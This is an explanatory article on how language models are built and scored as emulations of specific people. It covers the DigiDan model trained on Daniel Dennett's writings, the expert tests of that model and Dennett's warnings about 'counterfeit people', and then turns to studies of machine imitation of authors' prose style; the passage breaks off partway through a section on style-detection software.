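# How Faithfully Language Models Can Emulate Specific People

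## What it means to emulate a particular person, and how a match is scored

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Anyone can ask such a model to answer as somebody else, such as a nurse from Ohio, Sherlock Holmes or the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An emulation is a language model set up to respond as one particular real person would. Of these three, only Dennett can be emulated in this sense, because Holmes never existed and the nurse could be any of thousands of people.

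Social scientists want emulations that can stand in for survey respondents, who are slow and costly to question, and Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, mention using them to negotiate, work or date on a person's behalf. An emulation of an ordinary study participant, built from that person's own survey or interview answers, is usually called a digital twin, a term from engineering, where it means a virtual counterpart to a physical system. Research on role-play covers a wider range of personas, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Persona to Personalization*, sort into demographic types, well-known characters, and profiles developed from one individual's data. One system can combine all three. A Socrates who tutors a student is both an ancient Greek philosopher and Socrates in particular, and after some weeks of lessons has also adapted to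 that student.

How good an emulation is depends on what it is supposed to copy and how a match is scored. Studies differ on both, and the same emulation can look impressive on one measure and nearly useless on another.

### How a language model produces text

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities:

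p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. T is the temperature. When T is close to zero, the program nearly always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often, so the same question can produce a different answer the second time.

The numbers come from the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable values. During pretraining, the first phase of training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token in an enormous collection of books, encyclopedias and web pages. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant. Pretraining alone makes a crude emulation possible. If the text so far is an interview that ends with the line "Dennett:", the most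 likely continuation is the sort of thing Dennett would say, because transcripts in the training text tend to continue that way.

This procedure uses one set of probabilities, which information about a person can shift, and stores no separate Dennett. Peng and colleagues describe the shift in Bayesian terms. The base model has a prior, the spread of answers it would give for no one in particular. Information about the person turns the prior into a posterior, a spread that should be closer to that person's answers. A generic simulation, the same model with no information about the person, shows the prior alone. The emulation's individuation is the degree to which its answers differ from the generic simulation's in the way the real person's do.

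### Four ways to make a model speak as one person

The simplest method is to supply a name and rely on pretraining. It works only for people who are covered extensively in the training text, which is why Chen and colleagues treat it as ready-made for established figures. For a private citizen, the name doesn't help, and the builder can supply only general facts. This is commonly done through demographic simulation, in which the prompt gives a few lines on someone's political ideology, party, race, gender and age, followed by the question. The model then relies on whatever it has learned about people of that description.

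Putting a person's records into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, gives it far more information about them without changing its weights. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 Americans. Their prompt begins with an instruction that the model is simulating a specific real survey respondent, followed by the person's records, such as the transcript of a two-hour interview. It ends with up to four survey questions, their permitted answers and the required reply format. The prompts of Peng and colleagues contained each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters per person. Chen and colleagues point out that simulating a new person this way requires new text but no new training. However, long prompts cost more to process, and every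 model has a limit on how much it can take in at once.

A philosopher's thirty books and forty years of letters may well exceed the prompt's length limit, and retrieval is a way around it. The builder cuts the archive into passages and stores each one with a list of numbers that encodes its subject matter. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and pastes them into the prompt, so a question about free will brings up the pages on free will. Retrieval can miss a habit of mind that shows only across whole books, because it may not appear on any single page. Chen and colleagues observe that models that accept longer prompts can take in an entire novel without a retrieval step that breaks the persona into fragments.

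Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a chosen set of texts or answers. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Dennett. The extra training shifts the model's probabilities towards the new texts without erasing what it learned in pretraining. Chen and colleagues rate the method as highly effective. But each new person requires prepared data and a new training run, and converting raw text into training examples can lose information.

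Fine-tuning does not always use the target person's data. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the records and answers of other participants, then put the target person's records in the prompt. This training gives the model no new facts about the target. The model can learn how certain kinds of records tend to go with certain kinds of answers.

### What there is to copy

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for emulations, separates how a person says things from what they say. The first covers word choice, tone and sentence structure. The second covers consistency of opinion, memory of one's own past and soundness of reasoning. This scheme concerns language, but an emulation that stands in for someone needs more than that, so it helps to distinguish four things.

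Style is wording and tone. Opinion is what the person would answer if asked. Behaviour is what the person does when the choice has consequences, such as deciding in an experiment how much of five real dollars to share with a stranger. Judgment is how the person would assess a problem they have not met before, such as a new manuscript they are refereeing or a newly published philosophical argument they are replying to.

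A model that succeeds on one of these may still fail on the next, partly because the amount of evidence differs. Every sentence a person wrote is evidence of their style, so an author of a million words has left tens of thousands of samples of sentence rhythm. The same author may have stated a view on capital punishment only twice, and has stated none on a problem that has just arisen.

Moving from opinions to behaviour adds a difficulty, because people don't always act as they describe themselves. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves and what values they profess, but not how they act on these when money or reputation is at stake. Someone who sincerely describes herself as generous may still keep four of the five dollars, and an emulation based on her interview will portray her as generous.

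A model can correctly predict a person's judgment without reasoning as the person does. It can find the answer in the person's records, guess it from the person's party, or give the answer that most people give. On familiar questions, all of these methods may produce the same answer as the person's own reasoning, so a tester who sees only the answers cannot tell which method the model used. The answers are likely to differ on a new problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, makes a similar distinction between two claims. To claim that a model simulates people, a researcher must show that its answers match theirs and that the match survives harmless changes to the prompt and the task, such as labeling the options with letters instead of numbers. To claim that the model helps explain how people think, a researcher needs evidence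 about the process that produces the answers, which is much harder to get.

The four are not successive levels that begin with style. For example, an emulation might predict a referee's verdicts very well but write prose that nobody would take for the referee's.

### Counting matches

Any test has to keep the tested answers away from the model. This is manageable within the prompt. When Park and colleagues predict a person's answer to a survey question, they delete that question from the person's records, and when they predict a personality trait, they delete every question about that trait. Pretraining data is harder to control. If it includes the person's answer, or the textbook result of the experiment, the model may reproduce that instead of using the information about the person in the prompt. This is called leakage, and the surest protection is to use a question that nobody has published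 before.

For questions with a fixed set of options the simplest score is percentage agreement.

agreement = number of identical answers / number of questions

Exact-match accuracy gives no credit for near misses. If the person chose "strongly agree", an emulation that chose "agree" scores the same as one that chose "strongly disagree". Accuracy also depends on the number of options, since random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but only a fifth of questions with five options.

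Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so testers may use judges. In a forced-choice test, judges must pick out the real person's answer from among machine answers. With n answers, a judge who guesses at random is right 1/n of the time. Schwitzgebel and colleagues put Dennett's answer beside four from the machine, so chance was one in five, and random guessing would average two correct picks over their ten questions. The builder of the emulation wants a low score, as close to chance as possible.

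Du and colleagues use a multiple-choice test that looks similar and measures something else. The model receives a person's history and a new message, and must itself choose, out of four replies, the one that the person really wrote:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[choice = real reply]

The bracketed term is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and N is the number of trials. Higher scores are better, and random guessing is right one time in four. Recognising a reply is a different and probably easier task than writing one, so the same benchmark also has models write replies for another model to judge.

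Many survey answers are points on a scale, and for these Peng and colleagues use

accuracy = 1 − MAD / range

where MAD, the mean absolute deviation, is the average distance between the person's answer and the emulation's, and the range is the top of the scale minus the bottom. On a scale from 1 to 7 the range is 6. If the person answers 5 and the emulation 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because the formula is lenient. An emulation that answers 4 to every question is never more than three points off, so it always scores at least 0.5. If people's real answers are spread evenly over the seven points, answering 4 every time scores 0.71 on average, and picking a number at random scores 0.62.

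Correlation across people asks instead whether the emulations put people in the right order. For a single question,

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

where hᵢ is person i's answer, sᵢ is the answer of that person's emulation, and h̄ and s̄ are the averages over everyone. It reaches 1 when the emulations' answers rise exactly in step with the people's, and sits near 0 when the two have no linear relation. An error that is the same for everybody leaves it untouched.

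Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar demographics who rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they feel a lack of control. One answers 2 and the other 4.

| | Person who feels more in control | Person who feels less in control | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2 | 4 | | |
| Demographic simulations | 3 | 3 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Digital twins | 3 | 5 | 0.833 | 1 |

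Every simulated answer is off by one point, so the demographic simulations and the twins are equally accurate. The demographic simulations give both people the same answer, which makes the correlation formula divide by zero, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as a correlation of 0. The twins put the two people in the right order, so their correlation is 1. With only two people, the correlation is always 1 or −1 when the answers differ, so its size is uninformative here. Which score matters depends on the use. A campaign choosing whom to telephone first can tolerate the twins' error, but someone who wants to know what a particular person would answer cannot.

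A second kind of correlation is easy to confuse with the one above. Park and colleagues mainly take one person at a time and correlate across that person's *questions*. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses both kinds, calling them item-level correlation (across people) and participant-profile correlation (across questions). The two can differ enormously. Nearly everybody rates certain things high and others low, so a generic simulation that gives the same sensible answers for everyone will correlate with most people's answers across questions. But those identical answers get a correlation of 0 across people on any one question. Researchers usually average correlations of either kind by converting each one to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], taking the mean, and converting back.

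### Ceilings and baselines

People do not always agree with themselves. Park and colleagues put the same questions to the same participants two weeks later, and the share of answers that came out the same is the test-retest consistency, the practical ceiling for an emulation. Dividing by it gives

normalised accuracy = emulation's accuracy / person's own consistency

For example, if a person repeats 80% of their answers when asked the same questions again, an emulation that matches 60% of their answers has a normalised accuracy of 0.75 (0.60 / 0.80).

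The ceiling is a practical one, and an emulation can exceed it. If a person answers yes to a question four times in five, their answers on two separate occasions will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An emulation that always answers yes will match 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. Correlations across people can likewise exceed a measure's test-retest reliability. In standard measurement theory, the highest correlation a predictor can expect with a noisy measure is the square root of that reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 allows a correlation of up to 0.80.

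The other end of the scale needs fixing too. Random answers show how many points the format of the questions gives away for nothing. The most common answer, entered for everybody, shows how much of a score comes merely from people resembling one another. A demographic simulation shows how far the model gets on age, gender, party and the like, so that only the surplus can count as a gain from the person's own records. With a baseline chosen, the gain over it is

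gain = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Park and colleagues report this quantity as the share of the gap between baseline and ceiling that the emulation closes, usually with the demographic simulation as the baseline. It can differ considerably from normalised accuracy. If entering the most common answer for everybody would have matched 55%, the emulation with 60% agreement and a ceiling of 80% has a gain of 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. Its normalised accuracy is 0.75, meaning that it matches the person's answers three-quarters as often as the person does, but the guess, which ignores the person altogether, already has a normalised accuracy of 0.69. The gain can also be negative, when adding someone's records leaves the emulation further from that person than the baseline was.

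## A GPT-3 model trained on the works of Daniel Dennett

Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024, taught philosophy at Tufts University and wrote widely read books on consciousness, free will, evolution and religion. In March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, a small group of researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on most of his published work and called the model DigiDan. The group included Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Anna Strasser of LMU Munich. Schwitzgebel's son David later joined them, and their paper came out in the journal *Mind & Language* in 2023.

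GPT-3 is many generations out of date, so DigiDan's scores are now of historical interest. But unlike the subjects of most later studies, Dennett was alive and willing to help, so the researchers could ask him new questions, compare his answers with the model's, and then ask him what he thought of the model's answers.

### Building DigiDan

In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) describe pilots in which they fine-tuned Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, on Kant in English translation, then on a collection of philosophical blog posts, and then on about half of Dennett's publications. They judged informally that the better answers of this first Dennett model came close to what a first-year student might write when asked to describe Dennett's views. Curie without fine-tuning did much worse on the same prompts.

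For the full model, the researchers moved to Davinci, which is ten times the size of Curie, and used more text, 15 books and 269 articles totaling about three million tokens. Dennett gave them a folder of scans, web pages and Word documents. They removed headers, footers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand, because a model trained on pages with headers may start producing them. Then they cut the text into 1,828 segments averaging roughly 1,600 tokens.

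OpenAI's fine-tuning procedure took pairs of texts, a prompt and the completion that should follow it. The group left every prompt empty and used a segment of Dennett's writing as the completion. This trained the model to write like Dennett in general, without special practice at answering questions. In a pilot, they had used each passage as the prompt for the next and seen no appreciable gain. They trained the model on the whole set four times. The pilots had suggested that fewer passes help to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its new texts so closely that it loses its earlier flexibility.

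OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3 on nearly 500 billion tokens, compared with three million in the Dennett training data, so most of DigiDan's ability in English and philosophy came from pretraining.

The test prompt contained only the word "Interviewer", the question, and the word "Dennett" followed by a colon. In the pilots, Strasser and colleagues had opened the prompt with excerpts from real interviews on the relevant topic, and they found that the choice of opening text affected quality more than anything else they varied. Omitting the excerpts made the test of fine-tuning cleaner, but the published scores are probably somewhat lower than the same model could have reached with better prompts.

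### Ten questions and fifty answers

Dennett first answered ten questions, on topics such as God, free will, consciousness and whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain. His answers ranged from 40 to 122 words. He wrote them for the experiment, so the model's training data could not have included them.

The group then put each question to the model repeatedly. In *Results*, a post on his blog, Schwitzgebel (2022) explains how he chose which answers to keep. If Dennett's answer had X words, he cut the machine's text at the first full stop after X − 5 words, and he threw out any text that ended before reaching that length. He also threw out any text containing the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett", because the model had usually begun writing the next question. About a third of the responses failed one of these rules, so getting 40 usable answers must have taken around 60 attempts. For each question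 he kept the first four answers that passed, regardless of quality. He made the quotation marks and dashes uniform so that nobody could identify the machine's answers by their punctuation.

The rule against choosing answers by quality is important because the impressive samples of machine philosophy that had circulated since 2020 had usually been picked from many poor ones. Schwitzgebel later found that he had cut three machine answers at slightly the wrong length, but dropping the affected questions made no material difference to the results.

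Three groups of judges took the test. Dennett and Strasser nominated 25 experts on his work. Another 302 people followed a link from Schwitzgebel's blog. The other 98 had college degrees and came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The experts and blog readers saw all ten questions. For each one, they picked the answer they thought was Dennett's, then rated all five answers on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "exactly" like what Dennett might say. The Prolific participants saw five questions, learned only that one answer came from "a well known philosopher", and could earn an extra dollar by getting at least three right.

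| Judges | Number | Average correct | Share correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 5.1 of 10 | 51% | 20% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 4.8 of 10 | 48% | 20% |
| Prolific participants | 98 | 1.2 of 5 | 24% | 20% |

Schwitzgebel and colleagues had predicted that the experts would get 80% right. No expert got all ten questions right, one got nine, and most got between three and eight. Some of the correct picks were presumably lucky guesses.

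The blog readers' backgrounds help explain their score. Of those who took the test, 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64% had read more than a hundred pages of Dennett. Only the Prolific group resembles the general public, and it did barely better than guessing. Its result is weak evidence about how well the model emulates Dennett in particular, since people who have never read him can only look for the answer that seems most human or most like a philosopher's.

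The model did worse in the experts' ratings than in their picks. In the preliminary figures that Schwitzgebel posted, the experts gave Dennett's own answers an average of 3.5 and the machine's 2.3, which is close to "a little like what Dennett might say". So the experts did not mistake the typical machine answer for Dennett's. The picks were closer because there were four machine answers to one of Dennett's, and the model needed only one good answer among the four for some experts to pick it over his.

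The judges' success rate depends heavily on how many machine answers appear alongside Dennett's, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose judges pick each answer in proportion to how Dennett-like it seems, and that every machine answer has weight 1 and Dennett's has weight w. With four machine answers, the chance of picking Dennett's is w/(w + 4), which equals 0.51 when w is about 4.2. With only one machine answer, the same judges would pick Dennett's with probability w/(w + 1), or about 81% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, because the machine answers were far from equally good, but the same model and judges could have produced a much less striking result. Conversely, a reader of the blog pointed out that if an expert had first selected the best quarter of the machine's output, the judges might have done little better than chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that their scores would fall,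 but doubted they would fall that far.

### Robots, free will, Dave and Jerry

The experts' scores ranged by question from 5 to 20 correct answers out of 25. They did worst on the question that asked whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether a chess machine, to which we ascribe beliefs as a convenient fiction, differs in some important way from a human being.

Dennett answered that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still the old-fashioned way, to "have a baby". Five experts picked his answer, the number expected from blind guessing. Eleven picked a model-written answer that some existing robots already have beliefs and desires, with the work of the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks as the example. Eight chose a model-written answer about a chess computer's internal representations.

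The eleven had good reason. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett argued that having beliefs and desires is just being the kind of thing whose behaviour one can predict by ascribing them to it. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance and explicitly applied it to chess machines. He also liked to mention Brooks's robots. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, argues that DigiDan's answer was truer to Dennett's body of work than Dennett's own. By the end of his life Dennett had become much more sceptical about AI, but he had written far less in that vein, and the training gave his later writing no extra weight. DigiDan's answers therefore reflect a kind of average of Dennett's views over five decades rather than the views he held when he answered the questions in 2022.

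This makes it hard to say what a perfect emulation of Dennett would have answered. One of Schwitzgebel's readers suggested giving recent writings more weight in training. He thought this should be possible, though putting too much weight on too little text can make a model unstable. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman objected that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. Re-weighting the old texts doesn't address this objection. Dennett's answer was also an imperfect record of his own opinion. He told Schwitzgebel afterwards that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still regarded chess computers as agents of a very limited sort.

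The other question on which a machine answer beat Dennett's was about free will. In 40 words, his shortest answer of the ten, he replied that the questioner was already showing free will by asking for reasons and weighing them, and that nobody would want to lose this freedom: "We'd have to institutionalize you." Eleven experts preferred a machine answer that called the question huge and complex and began to distinguish types of freedom, starting with the absence of physical constraint. This is a standard opening for compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist even if physical causes determine everything we do. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, so the experts' choice was sensible, though the answer was bland.

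Schwitzgebel thinks that Dennett's reply had a wit and tightness that GPT-3's lacked, and several of his readers recognised it for that reason. At least one reader mistook it for GPT-3's. He knew that GPT-3 tends to drift to related topics with weak transitions, and he thought the line about institutionalising people was an example. Judges in a forced-choice test compare answers with their idea of the machine as well as their idea of the person, so an eccentric human answer can seem machine-written. Another reader wondered whether Dennett would have answered differently in an ordinary interview, without knowing that his words would appear beside a computer's. Schwitzgebel acknowledged that this might have influenced Dennett.

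On two other questions, judges could recognize Dennett's answer by his use of first names. One question was about David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the "hard problem" of explaining why brain activity comes with felt experience, and the other was about Jerry Fodor, who argued that people think in an inner language. Dennett had known both men for decades and wrote of them as "Dave" and "Jerry". The model used surnames because it had learned from books and articles, where scholars use them. A blog reader who scored five out of ten reported doing better towards the end, after noticing this. The Chalmers question was the second easiest of the ten for the experts. A judge who spotted "Dave" could identify Dennett without weighing any philosophical claims, and the 51% includes successes of this kind as well as failures caused by an unusual joke.

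Anachronisms could also reveal that an answer came from the model. In one answer on free will, it had Dennett say that *Freedom Evolves* would appear next year, though the book came out in 2003. Presumably the model had learned that sentence, or a similar one, from a text written in 2002, and it had no information about what year it was supposed to be.

### Sounding like Dennett and contradicting him

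Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that some machine answers had the right tone and vocabulary but took positions Dennett rejected, including on animal suffering and consciousness, two subjects he had written about at length. Nine of the 40 machine answers were never chosen by any expert. Interviewed for Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Dennett called most of the answers "pretty good" and a few of them nonsense or plain failures to get his views right. He added that he would sign on to a few of the answers "without further ado".

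Only someone who already knows Dennett's views can tell which of the model's answers are faithful to them. Strasser and colleagues published outputs from an earlier stage of the project, with Dennett's permission, in which they asked the Davinci model four times whether Dennett thought AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. Dennett thought that the term itself misleads, and that people who use it are usually describing something that doesn't exist even in human beings. He could consistently have rejected the term and still said that a machine might one day be conscious in every sense that matters, but none of the four answers did this. One did deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, which is roughly Dennett's premise, but it concluded that AI could never have it and missed how Dennett used the premise.

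The model also contradicted itself when the group asked what Dennett would say about the way people currently think of consciousness. In one answer it was the wrong way to think about it, and in another it was a magnificent achievement. The group had set the temperature at around 0.7, which allows some variety. A person can also be inconsistent, but Dennett would not have reversed himself on the central topic of his career from one minute to the next. When the group lowered the temperature, the answers varied less, but they also became evasive and more often began by remarking that there was no easy answer.

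Dennett's books made him harder to emulate. Philosophers often describe positions in order to attack them, and Strasser and colleagues worried in advance that the model would present an opponent's view from Dennett's books as Dennett's own. The fine-tuning doesn't mark which sentences he was asserting. The model learns which sentences about consciousness tend to appear in his books, and those include careful summaries of views he rejected.

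### Was it copying?

When the group presented its results, audiences sometimes objected that the model might only be reciting. If DigiDan had memorised long stretches of the training text, the experts who chose its answers would have been choosing Dennett's own words, and their mistakes would show nothing interesting.

*GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes two checks for whether the model had copied its training texts. The researchers first added those texts to the material searched by Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and ran the model's answers through it. Turnitin found an overall similarity of 5%, below the 10 to 15% threshold under which similarity is considered ordinary for honest work, and matched no passage to the training texts. Because Turnitin does not disclose its method, the researchers also searched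 for every string of six or more consecutive words that appeared in both the answers and the training texts.

They found five matching strings of seven words or longer and sixteen of exactly six. The longest is eleven words, mostly the title of one of Dennett's books. The others are titles or stock academic phrases, such as "there is no such thing as" and "of course it begs the question".

The phrase "figure out what it ought to do" occurs once in the training texts and once in the model's answers, in a reply to the robot question. None of the 25 experts picked that reply as Dennett's.

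The post doesn't report how much Dennett's own answers repeated his earlier work, a question someone raised in the comments. Without that figure, one can't say whether 21 short matches is more or fewer than Dennett would have produced himself. A search for matching strings also would not detect a model rewording a whole argument from one of his books. That would hardly be a fault in an emulation of a philosopher, since restating his arguments in new words is most of what one would want it to do.

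The experts' mistakes may have come from small-scale repetition, since Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the model overuses phrases typical of Dennett. If so, an expert who looks for those phrases will find more of them in the imitation than in the original, and choose the imitation. The answer about Rodney Brooks fits this explanation, because Dennett's own quick reply about robots in 2022 mentioned nobody. Imitators of a distinctive writer also tend to overuse the writer's typical phrases. This may be part of why Schwitzgebel, looking back in 2025, thought that DigiDan had captured Dennett's content better than his style, and that it lacked his sparkle despite having his mannerisms.

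### What the experiment left open

Each judge saw one short answer per question and could not ask a follow-up. Schwitzgebel stresses that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and must decide whether it is a machine. He had "no doubt" that experts given a longer exchange would soon have realised that they were not talking to Dennett. GPT-3 could process only about 1,500 words at a time and had no memory beyond them, so it could not have kept a long discussion going.

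The experiment also covers only one philosopher, and Dennett's work suited it unusually well, since few people leave three million tokens of clean, opinionated prose on a handful of connected themes. It is unknown how much of the result depends on that. Strasser and colleagues had planned to compare models trained on more and less of his work, but they describe only an informal comparison between the pilots and the full model. They stress that the outputs do not reliably match his views, and they recommended checking every output against the original writings. They also thought that only people who already knew an author's work could use such a model responsibly, which would exclude most people who want one.

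Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a newer model. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) noted that nobody had yet tried the experiment with GPT-4 and expected that it would give more sophisticated answers. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models across the disciplines, still uses the GPT-3 result as its example of machine-written philosophy. Dennett has died, so nobody can ask him new questions, but anyone with access to his writings could ask a current model the original ten.

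The newer study *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) had a model impersonate each of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science, who had rated their agreement with a list of philosophical statements from 0 to 100%. The model received each person's academic profile or philosophical beliefs and filled in the same questionnaire. The study covers many more people than DigiDan, but it measures opinions on statements that somebody else wrote, and its main comparison is between the two populations. Other studies have tested literary style. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), readers could not tell an invented AI poet from established ones. Unlike the DigiDan study, neither tested whether a model can write a particular thinker's answer to a question that is new to it.

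### Dennett's view of such copies

Dennett gave the group his files and his permission, answered the questions and helped find the judges. In return, the group agreed not to publish any of the model's text without his consent, and nobody outside the group could use the model. Strasser told Vice that it would be "ethically wrong" to build a replica of someone without asking.

He was nonetheless alarmed by where the technology was heading. In the same article he described GPT-3 as "a sort of automatic plagiarist", said that copyright came nowhere near addressing the dangers, and called for laws against some uses of such systems. He went much further in a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. There he called AI systems that pass for human beings "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted the law to ban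 making them and passing them along, as it does with forged money.

Dennett argued that even if people learn to detect artificial people, they will have to keep checking, and will be less inclined to take one another at face value. He also argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever controls a large supply of artificial people can undermine that consent. They can capture citizens' attention, play on their fears and talk them into policies that leave them easier to manipulate, or wear them out until they stop paying attention. He proposed watermarks like the pattern that protects banknotes from photocopiers, devices that would warn users of a fake, harsh penalties for removing the watermarks, and liability for companies whose products people misuse.

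*Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, from Philosophical Disquisitions, draws on Dennett's memoir to suggest that the DigiDan project may have added to his unease. This is only a guess, but a plausible one. The model was fairly crude and had been trained on his life's work in about an afternoon, yet he saw people who had studied him for years mistake some of its answers for his.

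Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay alarmist and disputed its picture of democracy, arguing that democracy needs the consent of the governed whether or not they are well informed. Other critics accused Dennett of inconsistency. They argued that if a system has beliefs whenever it is useful to treat it as having them, a convincing artificial person is no counterfeit. Philosophical Disquisitions rejects this objection, with good reason. Treating a chatbot as having beliefs works in some situations and fails in others. Having beliefs is also not enough to make something a person, on Dennett's theory or most others. And many artificial persuaders controlled by a few companies would be dangerous even if they all had minds. The same article is more critical of Dennett's forecast, because the technology can also strengthen people's ability to act for themselves,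 and his argument holds only if the harmful uses far outweigh the helpful ones.

DigiDan was hardly a counterfeit in this sense, since the judges knew that four of every five answers came from a machine and Dennett had agreed to everything. Dennett discussed a modest use for it, as a tool for finding and quoting passages he had written. Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who has built an emulation of Schwitzgebel called e-Schwitz, describes this as one end of a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. A model that only quotes will never misrepresent its author, but it can't help with questions the author never discussed. The further it goes beyond the text, the more useful it might become, but the more it risks turning generic or attributing to the author something he would have denied.

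## Imitating an author's prose, and whether judgment comes with it

DigiDan was one model of one philosopher. Later experiments cover hundreds of writers and use much better models, but most evaluate only the prose. In the best known, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Annie Ernaux, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They had both people and language models write passages of up to 450 words in each author's style.

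### Fifty award-winning authors

The human imitators were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Writers and models got the same instructions, which asked them to write their own version of a real passage by the author, based on a detailed account of what happens in it. The instructions also included 20 sample passages by the author and a description of the author's style.

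For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. They excluded from training the passages that the imitators had to recreate. Unlike DigiDan, which was trained on empty prompts, these models were trained on the same task on which readers would judge them.

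In each comparison, judges read one human and one machine passage without knowing which was which. For quality, they chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that better captured its voice. The 28 writers judged each other's work, as did 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, for a total of 10,920 comparisons.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and higher numbers favour the machine. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human's. Every comparison has one winner, so this works out as the square of the ordinary odds:

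odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Here p is the share of choices that went to the machine. The table gives the odds ratios with p in brackets. The shares for prompting were calculated from the formula, and those for fine-tuning are the published estimates.

| | Style, trained writers | Style, general readers | Quality, trained writers | Quality, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
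| Fine-tuning | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

An odds ratio of 8.16 means that the machine won only about three comparisons in four, but the reversal among the trained writers is still striking. They clearly preferred the human imitations to the prompted ones, then preferred the fine-tuned ones to the human imitations. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that trained writers preferred human work to prompted output 82.7% of the time. That figure probably counts each pair by the majority vote of its three judges, which would turn 73% into about 82.7%.

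The general readers' preferences are harder to interpret because these readers hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.10 on style in the prompting condition, compared with 0.58 for the trained writers. In their written explanations, general readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and how a character's inner life came across.

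Fine-tuning seems to have helped partly by removing the model's chatbot style. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained some of the trained writers' dislike of detectable text before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. Imitations were no better for authors with more published work. That would make sense if much of the improvement came from removing the chatbot style, which may take less text than learning a novelist's voice, but the experiment can't separate these two effects.

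The fine-tuned models beat other imitators, which is easier than matching the author. They were also given the content of each passage and never had to predict what Atwood would have chosen to write about, so a high style score doesn't show whether they could.

### How software tells authors apart

Most research on ordinary people's writing uses software instead of human judges. The software comes from forensic linguistics, the field that helps investigators work out who wrote a disputed text.

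An authorship attribution program learns from texts by a fixed list of people and names which of them most likely wrote a new text. Researchers often count its answer as correct if the true author is among its top five guesses. An authorship verification program takes two texts and decides whether one person wrote both. Some of these programs are language models that learned from the raw text. Others measure explicit features such as sentence length, punctuation, and the use of small words like "of" and "but", which people use without much thought.

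Style embeddings take a third approach. LUAR, the most common in recent work, learned from a vast collection of Reddit posts to convert any text into a list of numbers, so that posts by one user end up close together and posts by different users far apart. The similarity of two texts with lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

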